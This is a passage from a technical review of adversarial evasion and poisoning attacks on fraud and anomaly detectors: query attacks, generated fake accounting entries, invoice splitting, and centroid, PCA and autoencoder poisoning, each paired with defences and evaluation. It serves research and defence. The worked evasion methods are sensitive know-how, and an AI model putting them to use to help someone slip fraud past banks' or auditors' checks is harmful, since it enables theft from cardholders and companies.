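The neural network and the tree-based detector caught ordinary frauds about equally well on each kind of data except the hardest clusters, where the network did better. But the attack worked far better against the network in every case. On simulated payments, it succeeded in 80% of the first 300 attempts, so it became dangerous within a few hundred attempts. The network may be more vulnerable because an unusual value in one feature can outweigh all the others, whereas a tree's output stops changing once a feature has passed its last split.

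The simulated payments are the most realistic test of what a card thief can control, because their features kept their original meaning. On these payments, FRAUD-RLA succeeded against the random forest 28% of the time, only slightly more often than mimicry. On the European payments, the researchers had to choose at random which principal components the attacker could control, so the 64% success rate is less informative about real thieves.

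Two simplifications help the attacker. Feedback is immediate and unambiguous, and under the one-step assumption an accepted payment never enters a history that makes the next one look suspicious. However, the researchers also trained and tested on equal numbers of frauds and genuine payments, which makes the detector stricter than a bank could use. On simulated payments, the random forest had a precision of 95% and a recall of 82%, so it flagged about 4.3% of genuine payments. At a bank with a million payments a day, that would mean about 43,000 false alarms. A usable threshold would flag far fewer payments and let more frauds through.

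If the attacker lost a card with every refusal, the first 300 attempts on simulated payments would use up about 60 cards against the neural network and 228 against the random forest. Lunghi and colleagues do not present FRAUD-RLA as ready for use against a real system, partly because it cannot handle categorical features. They are working on a defence that trains the classifier to rely more on features the attacker cannot control or see.

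### Query attacks designed for images

Attacks on image classifiers can also work from the model's decisions alone. The Boundary Attack starts from an input that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it step by step towards the original image, checking after each step that the classifier still makes the mistake. HopSkipJump works similarly but uses groups of queries to estimate which direction to take. A third method, ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation), needs numerical scores. It changes a feature slightly in both directions and estimates the slope from the difference:

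∂s/∂xᵢ ≈ [s(x + h eᵢ) − s(x − h eᵢ)] / (2h)

where h is a small number and eᵢ changes only feature i. Estimating the slope for 20 features this way takes 40 queries.

These methods are poorly suited to card fraud because they use many queries to keep the change small and assume that the attacker can see the whole input. They also start over with each new image, whereas FRAUD-RLA applies what it learned from earlier payments to later ones.

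Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, adapted all three methods to tabular records. They built the model's decision threshold into the attacks, since fraud detectors rarely use a threshold of 50%. They also kept values realistic and blocked changes to fields that an attacker cannot edit. A new distance measure discouraged changes to fields that human reviewers often check, which is more relevant to loan applications than to card payments.

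The main experiment used the German Credit data, a public set of loan applications, with risky applications standing in for frauds. The three attacks targeted an ordinary supervised classifier. All of them succeeded every time without producing unrealistic values or changing any fixed field. The adapted Boundary Attack also made 64% fewer changes to fields that reviewers check, and the other two made 16% fewer.

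Cartella and colleagues then tried adversarial examples on a fraud detection system in production, which accepted 13.6% of them. The conference slides don't name the type of model in that system, so the result isn't evidence for or against one-class detectors. The contrast with 100% still shows that a perfect result against one's own model may mean little for a deployed system. But accepting 13.6% could be a serious loss if the system normally misses very few frauds.

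### Adversarial training with labelled frauds

Guo, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Securing the Deep Fraud Detector in Large-Scale E-Commerce Platform*, had full access to the model they attacked, so their results describe a worst case. The model was a supervised neural network that the shopping platform Taobao used to detect fake purchases, which sellers arrange to make their products look popular. The attack changed the features that count a buyer's interactions with each category of item over about 30 days.

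An attacker can easily add interactions but not remove them. Guo and colleagues therefore looked for the whole number of interactions δᵢ ≥ 0 to add in each category that would minimise the fraud score f(x + δ), subject to a limit on the total added. Their simplest method adds one interaction at a time, in the category where the gradient predicts the largest drop in the score. A stronger method also moves interactions between categories, and another allows fractional counts, then rounds them.

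The test data contained 300,000 transactions, about 30 genuine ones for every fraud. Without an attack, average precision (PR-AUC) was 0.892. With up to 30 added interactions, a one-step gradient attack reduced it to 0.787, the simplest of the new methods to 0.409, and the strongest to 0.238. With a Euclidean limit of 6, which allows one extra interaction in each of 36 categories, it fell to 0.205. If Taobao had tested only the one-step attack, it would have seen a loss of about 10 points instead of more than 65.

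The detector seems to have relied heavily on the absence of recorded interactions. About 67% of fraudulent transactions had none, compared with 4% of genuine ones. With 30 added interactions, the strongest attack hid 97.8% of the frauds that previously had none and 66.4% of the others. The model also adds one to each count and takes the logarithm, so the first interaction in a category has about 70 times the effect of an increase from 100 to 101.

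Guo and colleagues then defended the model with adversarial training. For each fraud in a training batch, they used the simplest of their new methods to generate an adversarial version, and the loss combined the two:

(1 − γ) L(x, fraud) + γ L(x + δ, fraud)

where γ sets the weight on the altered version. Average precision without an attack barely changed, at 0.890. Under the attacks they tested, it never fell below 0.859, even with 50 added interactions, although training had used at most 30. The defence also held against the two stronger methods, which had played no part in training.

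Labels make this defence possible. In Lo and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training on normal images alone made disguised anomalies harder to detect, whereas Taobao's model was trained on a disguised version of every fraud in its training batches. The attacker could also only add a limited number of interactions. A card thief can vary the amount of a payment over a much wider range, so adversarial training for card fraud would need to cover much larger changes.

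## Generative models that produce normal-looking fraudulent records

The attacks described so far change a fraudulent record until the detector classifies it as normal. An attacker can instead train a VAE on normal records and use its decoder to generate fraudulent ones. Here the VAE is the attacker's tool, and the bank or auditor may use a different kind of detector.

The attacker can draw a latent code z from the prior and decode it, which produces a new record unconnected to any particular fraud. Alternatively, the attacker can encode an existing record x, move its code by δ and decode the result:

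x̃ = dec(enc(x) + δ)

A PGD attack limits the distance between the altered record and the original, but it may push the record away from normal data. A latent attack's output always comes from the decoder, so it tends to look normal, but it may differ from the original in every feature.

The earlier autoencoder, which maps each record to the nearest point on the line x₁ = x₂, shows the difficulty. It decodes the fraud at (3, 1) to (2, 2) even with δ = 0, and (2, 2) has zero reconstruction error. But if x₁ is the payment amount and x₂ is the cardholder's past average, the thief cannot change x₂ and so cannot produce (2, 2). The only point on the line the thief can reach is (1, 1), which reduces the theft to a third of its original amount.

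### Why distance from normal data is not enough

The off-manifold argument depends on attacks making records look unusual, and here the attacker trains a generative model to prevent that. If fraudulent records had exactly the same distribution as genuine ones, any threshold on a score computed from the record alone would flag both at the same rate. A threshold that flags 0.1% of genuine payments would catch 0.1% of frauds.

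For an imperfect imitation, let D be the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of records. Then, at any threshold,

share of frauds caught ≤ share of genuine payments flagged + D

With D = 0.2 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, no detector can catch more than 20.1% of the frauds. This limit also applies to supervised classifiers that use the same features. Extra features may raise the limit by increasing D.

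*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that detection is not learnable, in the sense of reliably approaching the lowest possible error, when the normal and abnormal distributions overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) restates the definition of overlap as both densities being positive on a set of inputs that is not negligibly small. A one-class detector trains only on normal data, which do not show how much fraud falls in that set, so training cannot determine whether to flag those inputs. Card payments surely overlap in this way, since a thief can shop as the cardholder does. A one-class detector can still catch fraud outside the overlap.

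Low density is an unreliable sign of an anomaly. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that densities depend on how the data are expressed. Suppose the density of payment amounts is 0.02 per euro at €10 and 0.0005 at €1,000. A detector that uses the natural logarithm of the amount must multiply each density by the amount, giving 0.2 and 0.5. The €1,000 payment is then more unusual than the €10 payment on the first scale but less unusual on the second, even though both models are perfect. The ratio of the fraud density to the genuine density avoids this problem, because the same factor multiplies both, but estimating it requires examples of fraud.

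### Fake entries in a company's accounts

*Adversarial Learning of Deepfakes in Accounting* (Schreyer, Sattarov and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to journal entries, the individual postings that make up a company's accounts. Auditors search these entries with software that ranges from simple rules, such as a query for postings outside office hours, to statistical tests and autoencoders. The imagined attacker is an insider who can copy entries from the accounting system, train a model on them and post new ones, but cannot access the auditors' software.

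An attacker may replace a suspicious entry with several ordinary-looking ones, mainly to evade rule-based checks. Or the attacker may leave the suspicious entry in place and add similar entries, so that a rare pattern looks common to statistical tests.

The model is an adversarial autoencoder, which has an encoder and a decoder like a VAE but replaces the KL term with a third network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to distinguish the encoder's codes from random draws from a chosen prior, while the encoder learns to produce codes that the discriminator can't tell from those draws. In the main example, the prior is a grid of 25 two-dimensional Gaussians.

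After training, each Gaussian held entries from one accounting process, such as supplier invoices or automated payments. An entry's position within its Gaussian reflected details such as the amount, the ledger account or the supplier. Schreyer and colleagues then decoded closely spaced points across the latent space to map which points produce which values.

They judged this separation by inspection, and it was incomplete. In one example, the amount rose from 125.68 to 4,095.49 across ten entries decoded along a single coordinate, but the company code, ledger account and profit centre changed too. An attacker who wanted to change only the amount would have had to correct the other fields.

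The data were 307,457 real entries from one company's financial year and 533,009 synthetic ones. Both worked examples use the real data. In the first, an invoice for $47,632.45 exceeds the company's approval limit of $25,000, so it is replaced by five smaller entries that add up to exactly the same amount. The entries are 5%, 10%, 25%, 20% and 40% of the original, to the cent, which suggests that the amounts came from simple arithmetic rather than from the decoder.

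In the second example, a rarely used ledger account contains a single payment of $8,920, and the attack adds 15 generated entries to it. The four amounts printed in the paper average about $8,300, so the additions would total roughly $124,000 if the rest are similar. The attacker would have to offset that sum elsewhere, because auditors normally check the entries against the published accounts.

Schreyer and colleagues did not run audit software on the generated entries, so the study has no detection rate. *Adversarial Learning of Deepfakes in Accounting* instead reports the score from the attacker's own discriminator as robustness. On the synthetic data, the score was 0.49 to 0.54 for entries from the chosen region and 0.38 to 0.46 for entries from outside it. The discriminator receives only latent codes, so its score is weak evidence about what an auditor would notice in the finished entries.

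### The same model in the auditor's hands

Two months earlier, Schreyer, Sattarov and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of Accounting Anomalies in the Latent Space*, had used the same type of model on the same two data sets to find suspicious entries. Their anomaly score was

score = α · RE + (1 − α) · MD

where RE is the reconstruction error and MD the distance from an entry's code to the centre of the nearest Gaussian, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. They expected MD to expose rare individual values and RE to expose rare combinations of common values.

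To test the score, they added 95 artificial anomalies to the real data. With five Gaussians and α = 0.8, entries with rare values averaged 0.295, those with rare combinations 0.248, and regular entries 0.045. The averages for anomalies varied widely between training runs. The averages also give little information about false alarms. If just 0.1% of the regular entries scored as high as a typical anomaly, there would be about 307 false alarms, three times the number of anomalies.

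The attack seems well suited to defeating this score. An entry decoded from a point near the centre of a Gaussian should have a low MD, and its reconstruction error should also be low if the encoder maps it back to roughly the same point. The group had both the detector and the generated entries, but neither paper reports testing the detector on those entries.

### Whether a generated record is still a fraud

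In both accounting examples, the altered records still contain the fraud. The five smaller entries still pay out the full invoice, and the suspicious payment stays in the books alongside the entries added around it. A VAE that rewrites a whole record may remove the fraud. If the decoder turns a fraudulent payment of €2,000 into one of €30, a classifier that labels it genuine is not necessarily wrong. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, discusses this issue as semantic preservation. One of its examples is a loan applicant whose status changes from employed to unemployed. Only one field has changed, but the bank would now be right to refuse the loan.

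Reddy, Vivek and colleagues (2023), in *Chaotic Variational Auto encoder-based Adversarial Machine Learning*, did not check for this. They trained a VAE on 70% of each data set, passed the other 30% through it, and gave the output to a logistic regression and a decision tree. They call the attack white-box, but it does not use the classifiers' parameters or outputs, and the VAE's training loss does not reward wrong predictions.

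The "chaotic" versions replace the encoder's Gaussian noise with numbers from the logistic map, x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1 − x_t). These numbers lie between 0 and 1, so they shift every coordinate of the code in the same direction. Other versions use wavelet functions in the encoder and decoder. The table shows the range across all four versions of the attack.

| Data | Classifier | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
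| Credit card | Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.51–0.55 |
| Credit card | Decision tree | 0.90 | 0.50–0.52 |
| Loan default | Logistic regression | 0.60 | 0.50–0.57 |
| Loan default | Decision tree | 0.67 | 0.46–0.57 |

Reddy and colleagues describe the credit card task as fraud detection, but they list the data as credit-card default, meaning customers who failed to pay their bills. They also define their measure, AUC, as the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a classifier scores 0.5 whether it labels every record safe or every record risky. The first classifier would let every fraud through, while the second would stop every fraud but also block every genuine customer, and the published figures do not distinguish between them.

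Each prediction also seems to be scored against the label of the original record, so a VAE that copied records badly enough to erase the difference between the classes would produce the same fall to 0.5. This explanation is plausible because the latent codes had at most eight coordinates, while the credit card data had 23 features. The results show that the classifiers cannot classify the VAE's copies reliably, but they do not show that a fraudster could use those copies.

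Sampling from the prior makes the problem worse when fraud is rare. In *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns*, Sajja (2026) trained TVAE, a VAE for tabular data, on online card payments, 3.5% of which were fraudulent. When Sajja sampled from it freely, only about 0.03% of the generated records were labeled as fraud.

### Latent attacks on tabular classifiers

He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, did use the target classifier. They first checked how much information about the labels their VAE preserved. Classifiers trained on its copies were only 0.3 to 4.2 percentage points less accurate than classifiers trained on the originals. The attack then looks for a change δ to the latent code that minimises

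λ · max( f_y(x̃) − max_{i≠y} f_i(x̃) + κ, 0 ) + ‖δ‖²

where f_i is the classifier's logit for class i and y is the original label. The first part reaches zero once another class leads by the margin κ, and the second part keeps the code close to where it started. The attack needs gradients through both the decoder and the classifier, so it is white-box.

To measure plausibility, He and colleagues call an altered record an outlier if its latent code is too far from the training codes, allowing for how widely those codes spread in each direction. Their in-distribution success rate is the success rate multiplied by one minus the outlier rate. The table compares ordinary PGD with the VAE attack on a standard neural network. All figures are percentages.

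| Data | PGD success | PGD outliers | PGD combined | VAE success | VAE outliers | VAE combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 95.8 | 78.2 | 20.8 | 51.0 | 16.5 | 42.6 |
| Phishing websites | 96.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 98.0 | 17.8 | 80.6 |
| German Credit | 89.5 | 21.3 | 70.4 | 9.4 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| Electricity prices | 62.6 | 0.0 | 62.6 | 80.2 | 3.0 | 77.8 |
| Pen-drawn digits | 85.4 | 0.5 | 85.0 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 85.8 |
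| Forest cover | 95.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 | 36.1 | 56.7 |

None of the six data sets concerns fraud. The VAE attack has the higher combined score on five of them but fails on German Credit, which is the smallest, with 1,000 records, and the only one about lending. The VAE correctly copied just 74% of the categorical values in that set.

The combined score is approximate because successful attacks and outliers may not be independent. On the income data, between 34.5% and 51.0% of the VAE attacks could have both succeeded and stayed in distribution. The range for PGD is 17.6% to 21.8%, so even the lowest possible rate for the VAE attack is higher than the highest for PGD.

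A more serious weakness is that the outlier test uses the attacker's own VAE, in the same latent space where the attack is designed to keep its changes small. A detector that the defender trained separately might flag records that pass this test. The test may also be too lenient because, as printed, it compares the distance with a limit meant for the squared distance. For a code with eight coordinates, the limit would be 15.5 when it should be 3.9.

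The experiments do not test whether the original label is still correct for the altered record. He and colleagues train the VAE to separate the classes in its latent space, so moving a code from one cluster to the other may produce a record that really belongs to the new class.

The attack also changes many fields, an average of 4.7 of the 12 features in the income data. He and colleagues tried three ways to reduce this number, with little success. With the strongest version of one penalty, the attack's success rate fell from 51% to 29%, but it still changed about 4.6 features. A card thief who controls only the amount and time of a payment could not make most of these changes.

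Other results also suggest that a VAE is not an especially good tool for the attacker. Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues (2024), in *Deep generative models as an adversarial attack strategy for tabular machine learning*, trained TVAE and three generative adversarial networks (GANs) to produce altered records directly. An altered record counted as a successful attack only if it changed the prediction, stayed close to the original and obeyed the rules of the data, such as the rule that an average transaction cannot exceed the largest one.

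In all 12 tests, the TVAE attack's success rate was lower than the classifiers' ordinary error rate. Adding a step that repaired broken rules during training helped, but the attack's success rate still didn't exceed that error rate in eight tests. WGAN, one of the GANs, reached a 95% success rate in its best test. A genetic search, which uses no generative model, was the strongest attack in nine of the 12 tests.

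### Signals beyond a single record

If every payment has to look normal, the thief can take only a normal amount each time. For the earlier customer, who makes ten payments a month of about €50 each, stealing €3,000 this way takes 60 payments. That raises the monthly count from 10 to 70, which is unusual even if each payment looks normal. Similarly, an auditor who adds up one supplier's invoices over a few days could find the $47,632.45 total that was split across five of them.

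Most generators for tables produce each row independently, so they are of little use to an attacker who needs to imitate patterns across several rows. Sajja measured how far synthetic data depart from real data, on a scale where 1 is the difference between two random halves of the real data. TVAE scored 25.9 for the gaps between fraudulent payments and 20.6 for how often those payments triggered rules such as "more than three payments in an hour". On a separate set of online purchases, it scored 89.3 for the number of accounts that share a device or internet address.

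These figures come from tests of synthetic data, not of attacks. Because the generators do not produce account identifiers, Sajja assigned rows to accounts at random, which itself destroys much of the timing. The timing comparison also uses real fraud as its standard, but an attacker would want to avoid the bursts typical of fraud. The device result is probably more useful to a defender, because a thief who uses many cards from one device links them, however ordinary each payment looks.

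*Grad* (2025) addresses adaptive camouflage, in which fraudsters adjust their behaviour and connections to blend in with honest users. Its detector generates additional links between similar accounts to strengthen weak signs of fraud.

Facts the attacker cannot set are harder to fake. For a card payment, these include the card's and terminal's histories and the cardholder's reply to a confirmation request. In the accounting case, comparing the entries with the published accounts could reveal added entries that change the totals but would miss a split invoice that leaves them the same. Confirmation from the supplier could reveal the split, because an insider who can write to the company's ledger usually cannot write to the supplier's.

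## Poisoning detectors that retrain on incoming transactions

Spending habits change, so a detector that never retrains loses accuracy, as Thimonier and colleagues found with French card payments. Banks therefore retrain on recent payments. The easiest way to update a one-class detector is to add to its training set every payment that raised no alert and nobody has reported.

When a detector retrains on incoming transactions, any fraud it missed enters the training set as an example of normal behaviour, and the retrained model may be more willing to accept similar payments. An attacker who causes this deliberately is poisoning the detector. The attacker doesn't need access to the bank's training data, because the bank adds the payments itself.

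### Dragging a centroid

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how quickly this can happen to a very simple one-class detector. It stores the mean of n normal records, called the centroid c, and flags a record x if ‖x − c‖ > r. After accepting a record, it updates the centroid:

c ← c + (x − c)/n

With n fixed, every new record has the same weight and old records gradually lose influence. A version with unlimited memory raises n by one with each record, so each new record has less weight than the one before.

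The attacker wants the detector to accept a target record that currently lies outside the radius r. The best strategy is to submit a record exactly r from the centroid, towards the target record, which is as far out as the detector will accept. This moves the centroid by r/n, so the next record can be slightly closer to the target.

Suppose the detector looks only at the amount of a payment, with c = €50, r = €30 and n = 100. It accepts amounts from €20 to €80, and the attacker wants to make a payment of €110. A payment of €80 moves the centroid to €50.30. The detector now accepts amounts up to €80.30, and a payment of that amount moves the centroid to €50.60. After 100 such payments, the centroid is at €80 and the detector accepts the €110 payment.

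Against a fixed-weight detector, i poisoned records move the centroid by i/n radii. With unlimited memory, they move it by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, so the same attack needs at least 172 payments. The difference grows quickly with the distance the centroid must move. To get a €170 payment accepted, the attacker needs 300 payments against the fixed-weight detector and at least 1,909 against the one with unlimited memory. But a detector with unlimited memory also adapts more and more slowly to the genuine changes in spending that retraining was meant to track.

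Kloft and Laskov also examined a detector that makes room for each new record by deleting the stored record most similar to it. In simulations, the centroid still moved in proportion to the number of poisoned records. With many features it moved faster than under the simple rule, although the deletions might be expected to keep the training set diverse and slow the attack.

### How much traffic the attacker must control

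In this example only the attacker makes payments. Normally genuine records keep arriving and pull the centroid back. Let ν be the attacker's share of the records and D the centroid's displacement in radii. On average, each new record moves the centroid outwards by ν/n because of the attack, and back by (1 − ν)D/n because of genuine records. The two balance when

D = ν/(1 − ν)

An attacker who controls 5% of the records can therefore expect to move the centroid by no more than 0.053 radii, or €1.58 in the example, however long the attack lasts. To move it by a full radius, the attacker would need to control half of all records.

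This calculation assumes that the detector accepts every genuine record. As the centroid moves, some genuine records fall outside the radius and stop pulling it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard that stops updating and restores a safe earlier model if the false-alarm rate exceeds a limit α. The expected displacement is then at most

[ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

which is 0.058 for ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, so the safeguard keeps the limit close to the original one.

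In a test of the theory on 2,950 ordinary web requests and 20 classes of exploit, an attacker who knew the algorithm and all the training data needed to control 5.5% to 15.2% of the training records, depending on the exploit. For the exploit with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, a simulated attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. These shares are fairly low because the exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii beyond the detector's boundary. Records farther beyond it would need a larger share.

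A centroid that describes one customer's payments is much easier to poison than one that describes all of a processor's customers, although the damage is limited to that customer. At a processor with a million payments a day, 5.5% is 55,000 payments a day, which no card thief could make. But if a customer makes ten payments a month, a thief who adds five has a third of the records and can push that customer's centroid by up to half a radius.

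### Rotating a subspace

A year earlier, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, had studied poisoning of a detector for unusual traffic in large computer networks. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which normal data vary most. The anomaly score is how much of a record remains after removing those directions. The attacker adds extra traffic while the detector is training so that they can later flood part of the network without raising an alert.

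An invented example with two network links shows why this works. Traffic normally swings by 10 units either side of its average on link A (a variance of 100) and by 2 units on link B (a variance of 4). If PCA keeps only one direction, it keeps A, so a flood of 40 units on B leaves a residual of 40 and raises an alert. Suppose the attacker makes traffic on B swing by 40 units instead of 2 in a tenth of the training intervals. The variance of B rises to about 164, PCA keeps B instead of A, and the later flood leaves no residual. Ordinary swings on A now look anomalous, so false alarms also rise.

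Swings of 40 units might themselves raise alerts, so a patient attacker starts with smaller swings and increases them each time the detector retrains. Rubinstein and colleagues also tested this gradual attack.

Rubinstein and colleagues' defence, ANTIDOTE, replaces ordinary PCA with a version based on robust statistics, which limit the influence of extreme values. In the example, the median size of a swing after the poisoning is still 2 units on B, compared with 10 on A, so a method that ranks directions by the median keeps A. They found that poisoning had little effect on the robust detector, which kept a much better balance between missed attacks and false alarms than ordinary PCA.

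### An autoencoder that resisted, and then did not

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) reported that an autoencoder was much more resistant to poisoning. The data came from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant built for security research. The attacker controls one sensor and wants the detector to accept a false reading, such as a low water level in a full tank, which would make the tank overflow. The attacker knows the model and its retraining schedule, but the detector retrains only on readings that raised no alert.

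The researchers tried two ways of choosing the poisoned readings. One moves in steps from normal readings towards the planned attack and takes a smaller step whenever the detector raises an alert. The other works backwards through the training process to estimate how each poisoned reading would change the detector's later error on the attack. An attack counted as successful only if the retrained detector missed it and raised no false alarms on normal data.

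Neither method could hide any of the ten recorded attacks at full size. Four attacks passed after Kravchik and Shabtai shrank them, and one of those needed no poison because its error was already below the threshold. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of the four, and a lower threshold stopped the fourth. Kravchik and Shabtai suggested that the laws of physics link the readings, and that a small network has too few parameters to accept the attack without also changing its output on normal data.

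Later the same year, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) reported a very different result on the same plant. The researchers simulated seven of the sensor attacks by altering normal readings, because they could not recover the true readings from the recorded attacks. The stepwise method hid all seven when the autoencoder read two time steps at once, and six of seven when it read 10, 20 or 30. Several attacks needed only one poisoned sequence.

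The size of the attacks probably explains part of the difference. In one of the recorded attacks, the false reading reached 1.814 on a scale where the highest training value was 1, whereas the simulated attacks changed a reading by at most the width of the normal range. But size can't explain all of it, since two of the successful attacks targeted models of the same four signals, and in the earlier study such models had resisted even shrunken versions of the attacks. The original finding is therefore weak evidence that autoencoders resist poisoning in general.

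Longer sequences and lower thresholds made poisoning harder. One attack needed a single poisoned sequence when the autoencoder's input covered two time steps, but 15 when it covered 30. Kravchik and colleagues found that they could lower the threshold from its default of 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms on this data set. A bank probably could not lower its threshold that much without causing false alarms, because genuine payments vary far more than the readings of a well-run plant.

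Payments differ from the plant in other ways too. If water flows into a tank, the water level must rise, but no such law links a customer's next payment to the last one. Customers change jobs, move house and buy cars, so a gradual rise in spending looks normal. A thief can also settle for a smaller sum or a different customer if the original plan fails. On the other hand, the plant's attacker supplied every reading from the chosen sensor, while a thief supplies only a tiny fraction of a bank's payments. Cardholders also complain about payments they did not make, which gives the bank labels that don't depend on the detector.

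### A poisoning campaign against a bank

Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, extended the substitute-model attack on bank transfers to detectors that retrain. They used transfers from an Italian bank with synthetic frauds added and attacked six detectors. Five were ordinary supervised classifiers, and the sixth combined a random forest with an autoencoder, so the results are weak evidence about purely one-class detectors.

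As in the earlier tests by Carminati and colleagues, the attacker can see the victims' past transfers, and a black-box attacker trains the substitute on older transfers from the same bank. A gray-box attacker also knows the features and the retraining schedule.

The attacker submits only transfers that imitate the victim's habits and that the substitute model accepts. If the bank also accepts a transfer, that transfer enters the training data labelled as genuine, and the attacker tries larger sums after the next retraining. A single alert ends the attack on that victim. Paladini and colleagues averaged results over three simulations, each covering 30 victims and two months.

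The table shows the total amount that an attacker who favours a few large transfers steals from a bank that retrains its detector every two weeks. The defence is the countermeasure Paladini and colleagues propose.

| Detector | Black-box, no defence | Black-box, with defence | White-box, no defence | White-box, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | €238,913 | €36,243 | €871,092 | €360,892 |
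| Support vector machine | €349,876 | €30,637 | €1,029,231 | €161,967 |
| Neural network | €273,443 | €151,071 | €488,120 | €374,888 |
| Random forest | €65,107 | €4,330 | €347,093 | €126,509 |
| XGBoost | €264,530 | €0 | €468,046 | €146,059 |
| Random forest with autoencoder | €62,549 | €54,517 | €279,612 | €210,141 |

Without the defence, the bank eventually raised an alert for 53% to 91% of victims when the attacker had limited knowledge. The median time before an alert ranged from about 3 to 16 days, which was long enough for the attacker to cause large losses. The bank never raised an alert for the white-box attacker.

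The detectors in this study were also unusually strict. They flagged between 4% and 9% of genuine transfers, and at least three quarters of their alerts were false. A bank that could not handle so many alerts would have to set a higher threshold and would probably lose more. But the simulation leaves out complaints from victims, some of whom would surely notice the missing money, which makes the losses look larger.

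It is less clear how much of the money came from poisoning the model. When the attacker had limited knowledge, the accepted attack transfers made up about 0.01% to 0.02% of all transactions. A share that small would barely move a centroid that covers all customers. A supervised classifier can react more strongly to a few unusual examples. But the accepted transfers also change the victim's aggregated features, so a second transfer to the same account looks less suspicious than the first even if the model never retrains.

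The experiments compared weekly with fortnightly retraining but included no fixed model, so they cannot separate the effect of retraining from that of the altered histories. The retraining interval generally made little difference, which suggests that the altered histories may have mattered more. The exception was the neural network, which lost between €728,843 and €913,697 to a white-box attacker with weekly retraining, nearly double its losses with fortnightly retraining.

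### Training on imitated fraud

The countermeasure adapts adversarial training to raw transfers. The bank picks genuine transfers at random and keeps their amounts and times, which an attacker can imitate. It replaces details that an attacker would find hard to match, such as the receiving account and the IP address. It then recomputes the aggregated features, selects the altered transfers that its current model classifies as genuine, labels them as fraud and retrains the model.

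The "up to 100%" reduction in losses reported in the paper's abstract applies only to attackers with limited knowledge, and mostly to XGBoost. Against a white-box attacker, the defence cut losses by 18% to 84%. It helped least with the random forest with an autoencoder, where losses to one black-box attacker rose by 32%.

The defence also increased false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. A detector that flagged 5% of genuine transfers would flag 5.7% to 9.1% with the defence. Most of the benefit came from catching the attacker's first transfers. Once one got through, the bank was less successful at stopping later ones, and in some tests the weekly growth in stolen money was higher than without the defence.

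### Delaying, limiting and checking updates

Other defences change how the bank retrains, most directly by waiting for labels. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, investigators had blocked most compromised cards within ten days, so a bank that waited two weeks before training on payments could remove most of the frauds on those cards. When it caught a fraud, it could also review the account's earlier payments and remove any that the thief had made. However, the model would always be two weeks out of date, and small frauds that nobody reports would still enter the training data.

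A bank can also limit how far an update moves the model. For a centroid, it can increase n, or limit ν by capping the weight of any one customer or merchant. It can also cap the movement directly. If the centroid in the earlier example could move by at most €1 a week, the attacker would need 30 weeks instead of 100 payments. The cap would also apply to genuine changes, so the detector would raise more false alarms every December.

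Robust statistics help less against gradual poisoning than the ANTIDOTE result might suggest, because they protect against extreme records and a careful attacker submits records that the detector already accepts. Suppose genuine payments are spread evenly between €20 and €80, and an attacker adds payments of €80 until they make up a tenth of the data. The mean rises from €50 to €53 and the median rises from €50 to €53.33, so the median is no safer. If the added payments were €500 each, the mean would rise to €95 and the median would still be €53.33.

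Paladini and colleagues found much the same when they used an autoencoder to filter unusual transfers out of the training data. Compared with no defence, the change in the average amount stolen by black-box attackers ranged from a 19% fall to a 46% rise, depending on the detector. The poisoned transfers imitated the victims' own habits, so few of them looked unusual enough to be filtered out.

The bank can keep an older model and compare each update with it. Suppose poisoning has moved the centroid from €50 to €60, so that the detector accepts payments from €30 to €90. The old model would flag everything between €80 and €90, and investigators could check a sample of those payments before the bank adopts the new model. The old model should be months old and trained on verified data, since last week's model would differ too little to reveal a slow attack.

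The bank can also test each new model on a fixed set of verified genuine payments. In the example, payments between €20 and €30 now raise false alarms, which Kloft and Laskov use as the signal to stop updating and restore the safe model. They suggest storing new data for a period such as 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably. An attack on 30 customers would hardly change that rate across a whole bank, so the bank would need to compare rates for individual customers. At that level, a few genuine purchases can look just like an attack.

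## Measuring robustness on fraud data

Suppose a bank handles one million payments, 0.17% of them fraudulent, as in the public European card data. That makes 1,700 frauds and 998,300 genuine payments. A detector with 90% recall catches 1,530 of the frauds. If it also flags 1% of genuine payments, it raises 9,983 false alarms. The table shows the effect of an attack that cuts recall to 20%.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
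|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 1,530 | 340 |
| Frauds missed | 170 | 1,360 |
| False alarms | 9,983 | 9,983 |
| Precision | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| Accuracy | 98.98% | 98.87% |

The detector misses eight times as many frauds, but its accuracy falls by only about a tenth of a percentage point. A detector that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 99.83%, higher than the accuracy in either column.

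Many studies of one-class detectors use AUROC, which has a milder form of the same weakness. It compares recall with the share of genuine payments flagged, and it barely changes when that share rises from 0.1% to 1%. But at 90% recall, that rise cuts precision from 60.5% to 13.3%.

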